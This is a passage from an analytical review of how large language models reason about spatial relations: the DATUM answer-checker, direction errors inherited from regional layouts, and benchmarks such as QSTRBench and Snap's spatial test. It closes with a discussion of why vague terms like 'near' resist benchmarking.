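Wang tested DATUM on GPT-4o's answers to 585 map questions. According to the published answers, GPT-4o got 158 of the questions wrong. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as its language model, DATUM judged 87% of GPT-4o's answers. It accepted 374, 4 of them wrong, and rejected 133, 9 of them right. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in catching wrong answers, was 0.95.

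Wang compared this with having language models judge the answers, solve the questions again or both, which gave F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.81. DATUM could leave out difficult answers, while many of these methods gave a verdict on nearly every one. This doesn't fully explain DATUM's advantage, because the methods that used GPT-6 Sol for both judging and solving left out 18 to 21% of the answers, more than DATUM did, and still scored only 0.76 to 0.80. When Wang sent DATUM's reports back to GPT-4o, the model corrected 103 of the 124 wrong answers DATUM had caught, compared with 84 for the best judge.

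One question was about the second-nearest park to the Tower of London. The coordinates supplied put three parks about 168, 195 and 223 metres away. GPT-4o chose the one at 195 metres and the checker, DATUM, accepted it, although the published answer was the one at 223. DATUM's check was correct for those coordinates, but the Tower covers about five hectares, so differences of less than 30 metres depend on where in it one measures from.

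In another case, the question was which bus terminal is nearest to Ambarkhana, an area of Sylhet in Bangladesh. The language model in DATUM translated this as the terminal nearest to Sylhet. The calculation was correct for the altered question, so DATUM accepted a wrong answer. The report shows which place DATUM used, so a careful reader could spot the mistake.

The evaluation hardly tested how DATUM handles vague words. Only 2 of the 585 verdicts were contingent, and choosing one meaning at random for each ambiguous question lowered the F1 score only from 0.95 to 0.94. Wang has good evidence that recalculating distances and directions catches mistakes, but not that testing several meanings helps much. A better test would use questions about "near" that people disagree about, such as whether Llandow is near the town on Hall and Jones's map. DATUM should then give contingent verdicts for the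 disputed villages and definite ones for Aberthin and Llantwit Major.

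## Direction and containment, where the answer is definite

"North of" and "within" have no vague threshold. If language models fail with these terms too, vagueness can't be the whole reason for their trouble with "near" and "far". Abayomi-Alli and colleagues' questions about UK wards covered direction and containment as well as distance, but a wrong answer about an obscure ward may only reflect missing information about its location. Other researchers have avoided this problem by asking about famous cities or by putting all the necessary facts into the prompt. Models from 2023 often got the directions between famous cities wrong. When the prompt contains all the facts, the best recent models get nearly every question about direction right.

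### San Diego and Reno

Reno, Nevada is north-west of San Diego, California, but most people think it is north-east. The psychologists Stevens and Coupe found this in 1978, when they asked people in San Diego to draw the direction from memory. They argued that people remember how the states are arranged and work out the directions between cities from that, rather than remembering how every pair of cities is arranged. Nevada is mostly east of California, so Reno seems to be east of San Diego. But California slants towards the south-east, and San Diego, at 117 degrees west, is further east than Reno, at 120.

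In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 made the same kind of mistake. They asked 14 questions of the form "What is the intercardinal direction from [City 1] to [City 2]?", ten times each. The intercardinal directions are north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. The paper describes the cities as American, but only six of the pairs are entirely within the United States.

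In seven of the questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the ten answers each model got right:

| From | To | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Delaware | Philadelphia | north-east | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego | Reno | north-west | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis | Milwaukee | north-east | 0 | 10 | 0 |
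| Tijuana, Mexico | San Antonio, Texas | south-east | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland, Oregon | Toronto | south-east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco | Chicago | south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | Philadelphia | south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 got 33% of the misleading pairs right, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama-2 7%. On the other seven questions, all three scored between 86% and 89%. Guessing among four directions would give 25%, so GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, which points to a systematic error and not just missing knowledge.

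The paper's overall scores are 55.3% for GPT-4, 47.3% for GPT-3.5 and 44.7% for Llama-2. These are slightly too low because the paper divides the number of correct answers by 150, although each model was asked only 140 questions. The correct figures are 59.3%, 50.7% and 47.9%.

GPT-3.5's success with San Diego and Reno is odd, since it got no answers right for the other two misleading pairs within the United States. San Diego and Reno are the standard example of the human mistake, so GPT-3.5 may have picked up the answer from psychology texts.

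Fulman and colleagues suggest that the models learned the errors from texts that contain human mistakes or simplify the geography. A model with a coarse map would make the same errors even if every text were accurate. If it places each city roughly in the middle of its state, it will put Reno north-east of San Diego. The map that Gurnee and Tegmark's probe found inside Llama-2 was probably too coarse to show which of the two is further east. But missing knowledge can't explain every case, because GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still got the direction wrong.

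### Is Toronto south-east of Portland?

Some of these questions are less definite than they look. On an ordinary flat map, the line from Portland to Toronto runs 4 degrees south of due east. On a globe, the shortest route starts about 12 degrees north of due east, so "north-east" could also be a reasonable answer. For Monaco to Chicago and Rome to Philadelphia, the models most often answered "north-west", and the shortest routes do start in that direction.

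The models are unlikely to have calculated flight paths, and by latitude Toronto is south of Portland. Still, the prompt didn't specify which meaning of direction applied, and these three questions account for 90 of the wrong answers. Without them, GPT-4 got 23 of its 40 answers to misleading questions right, or 58%.

The questions that weren't meant to mislead have problems too. All three models always answered correctly that New York is north-west of Lisbon. But a model that answered "north-west" for every trip from Europe to the United States would also get that question right, while getting the ones about Monaco and Rome wrong.

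Fulman and colleagues also counted New York to Quito, in Ecuador, as a question without a misleading region. But South America lies mostly to the south-east of North America, and Quito is slightly further west than New York. GPT-4 got this question wrong all ten times, usually answering "south-east", the mistake the study was designed to detect. It got all 60 answers right on the other six questions in that group.

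The study is good evidence that these models inherited errors from larger regions, but 14 questions are too few to show how common the problem was. The study also tested only old models.

### Lakes, islands and roads

Questions about an imaginary walk can be answered without any knowledge of real places. If someone walks south on the eastern shore of a lake, the lake is to the west. On the east shore of an island, the sea is to the east. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, put 5,760 such questions to 28 models. They made the questions from six templates by varying the directions, the person and the way of travelling, which ranged from walking to unicycling. There were eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

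In their earlier study, the best model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 60%. In 2025, it was OpenAI's o1, with 92%. o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

Most of o1's remaining errors came from a single template. In one version, someone walks east along the south side of an east-west road, and the question is "In which direction is the road?" The expected answer is north. o1 got 55% of this template's questions right. Each template supplied a sixth of the questions, so o1 must have got about 99% of the others right.

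GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right. It seems to have taken the road questions to be about which way the road runs, since 91% of its answers gave a direction along the road. Cohn and Blackwell accept that the wording could be better, but doubt that this explains the whole effect. They suspect that the training data included the benchmark, though in that case GPT-4.5 should have done well on the road questions too.

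Details that don't affect the answer also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with walking and hiking, and worst with unicycling, racing and driving. A program that worked out the geometry would do equally well with all of them.

A model can get a perfect score on this benchmark without a general grasp of direction. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. At first it got only 4.4% of the questions right, mostly because it repeated a direction from the question. After fine-tuning on about 78% of the questions, it scored 100%. But when they fine-tuned it on the simplest lake template alone, it gave the opposite of the right answer to every island question, because it had learned a rule that works only when the shore surrounds the water.

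### Combining two relations

A composition question gives two relations and asks what follows from them. For example, if A is north of B and B is east of C, where is A relative to C? If C is at (0, 0), then B is at (*q*, 0) and A is at (*q*, *p*), where *p* and *q* are positive distances. A is therefore north-east of C, whatever the values of *p* and *q*.

Sometimes several answers are possible. If A is north-east of B and B is south of C, then A must be further east than C, but it could be north-east, east or south-east of C, depending on the distances. A composition table lists the possible answers for every pair of relations.

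Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?*, asked seven reasoning models to fill in two such tables. The first covered directions between regions, which have width and height. If field B is directly east of a tall field C, and field A is directly north of B, then A may still be level with part of C. So A could be east or north-east of C. If the fields were points, A could only be north-east of C.

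The researchers scored each answer by dividing the number of relations it shared with the correct answer by the number that appeared in either. If the correct answer is "north-east or east", a model that answers only "north-east" scores a half.

They then replaced the names of the relations with meaningless ones. With ordinary names, a model can get some answers without any spatial reasoning, by recalling a published table or simply by joining "north" and "east" into "north-east". With new names, it has to use the definitions in the prompt. In a third version, they kept the names but left out the definitions. These are the average scores for directions:

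| Model | Names and definitions | New names | No definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.7% | 62.6% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 86.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4% | 30.3% | 19.9% |
| Grok 3 mini | 89.1% | 68.0% | 16.6% |

With names and definitions, o3 scored highest of the seven models and Grok 3 mini lowest. The new names lowered every score, but Gemini still got 86%, which shows that the prompt contained enough information to work out most of the answers. The much larger drops for o3 and Claude therefore suggest that they had relied heavily on the familiar words.

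Gardelakos and colleagues conclude from the last column that the models had no prior knowledge of this system of directions. That may be right, but it doesn't show that they lacked knowledge of directions in general. There are several formal systems of compass directions, and without the definitions the question didn't specify which one to use.

The second table covered containment and contact, using RCC-8, a set of eight relations between two regions. The regions can be apart, touch at the edge, overlap partly or coincide. Either region can also lie inside the other, with or without touching its edge, which gives the other four relations. For example, Madrid is inside Spain without touching its border, and Spain and France touch only at their edges, so Madrid and France are apart.

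Renaming the containment relations made little difference. o3 scored 99.6% with the usual names and 99.4% with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst of the seven models with the usual names, rose from 88.6% to 97.2%, because it had run out of space while reasoning about the original version and returned some empty answers. So o3 could reason from unfamiliar names for containment relations, and its poor result for renamed directions must have a more specific cause.

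### QSTRBench

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, May 2026) is a larger benchmark that includes both kinds of relation. It tested 32 models on 1,806 questions about nine sets of spatial and temporal relations. Most were composition questions. Others asked for the reverse of a relation, or which relation could come next if the objects moved or changed shape. An answer counted as correct only if it listed all the right relations and no wrong ones.

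GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored highest at 92%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from two years earlier, scored 6%, and the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored even lower.

GPT-5.1 scored only 22%, while its predecessor, GPT-5, scored 90%. GPT-5.1 adjusts how long it reasons, and it wrote an average of 24 tokens (pieces of text) per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5. Its score therefore reflects how little it reasoned more than its ability.

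For directions between points, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 99 questions right. Four weaker models, including GPT-4o, failed to infer that A is north of C when A is north of B and B is north of C. No model got all 80 RCC-8 questions right, but GPT-5 came close, getting 74 to 77 right in each of three attempts. Almost all its mistakes were on questions about which relation could come next.

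The hardest set had 22 relations, some of which depend on whether one region lies in a hollow of another. Grok 4 did best on it, with 79%. GPT-5.2 averaged 78%, but it gave the right answer in all three attempts for only 67% of the questions.

Cohn and Blackwell also renamed relations, using made-up words such as "asharge" and "veniend" based on letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*. This generally made little difference to accuracy, which agrees with the containment results from Gardelakos and colleagues. However, they tested this effect only on o1 and not for directions.

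A harsher test swapped the names of the RCC-8 relations, so that the name for "apart" now meant "partly overlapping". A model relying on its memory of the published table would get many of these wrong, but o1 scored 80%. It also scored 81% with the usual names and no definitions. It could evidently answer from memory when the prompt gave no definitions, and follow the prompt's definitions when they conflicted with memory. Its score fell to 53% when the names were made up and small text diagrams replaced the definitions.

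Real places make containment even harder, because the model has to recall the facts as well as combine them. *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs* (Xie, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on US states and time zones. According to Cohn and Blackwell's summary, the models did better than chance but were unreliable. In *UrbanGeoEval*, Bao, Qi and colleagues argue that many tests mix recall with spatial logic. Their benchmark tests the two separately, supplying the necessary geography for 3,148 reasoning tasks.

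### Frontier models in 2026

GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models have done well on other spatial tests. In June 2026, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published a benchmark for augmented reality and games. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports results for 16 models, led by GPT-5.5 with 93.8%, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 92.5% and Kimi K2.6 with 90.0%. Nine models got every question about spatial relations right.

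The benchmark has only 80 questions, and GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by one question. The questions are about objects in three-dimensional scenes, not maps or real places, and some require the answer as a sequence of operations like those in a game engine.

All 16 models failed two tasks that depended on left and right. In one, the models had to give the direction of a sideways step to the left, and many gave the direction of a step to the right. Snap attributes such errors to confusion about conventions, such as which way the axes point and whether a turn to the left counts as positive. Some answers in this category also failed because they left out a required operation, so the scores partly measure whether a model writes code in the expected style.

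On Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, which uses a flat grid, GPT-5.4 scored 99%. Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark.

### Why "near" is missing from these tests

Progress on definite relations is little evidence of whether models interpret "near" and "far" as people do. But given that progress, if a current frontier model is told how far apart two places are and still misuses "near", the cause is probably not an inability to reason about simple spatial relations.

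The benchmarks can't be used to study how models interpret vague terms like "near", because every relation they test is either defined in the prompt or has a fixed meaning. Defining "near" as "within one kilometre" would make it as definite as "north of", and the model would no longer have to judge its meaning from context, as people do.

Composition is also a poor test of "near". Cohn and Blackwell considered two sets of distance relations for QSTRBench, but left them out because their composition tables are "uninteresting". A simple version shows the problem. Suppose that "near" means within one kilometre and "far" means anything beyond:

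| A and B | B and C | Possible distance from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| near | near | up to 2 km, so near or far |
| near | far | near if A lies towards C, otherwise possibly far |
| far | near | near if C lies towards A, otherwise possibly far |
| far | far | near if A and C are on the same side of B, otherwise possibly far |

Both answers are possible for every combination at any threshold, so a model could fill in the whole table correctly by always answering "near or far".

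There is also little reason to expect training on definite relations to improve a model's use of "near". Andreakis and colleagues fine-tuned their small Gemma model on a composition table for compass directions, then gave it the questions about lakes, islands and roads. It scored at most 7.2%, which is worse than guessing, although both tasks use the same eight compass words. A larger model might transfer more of what it learned, but transfer to "near" would be harder because "near" depends on a distance threshold, which no composition table contains.
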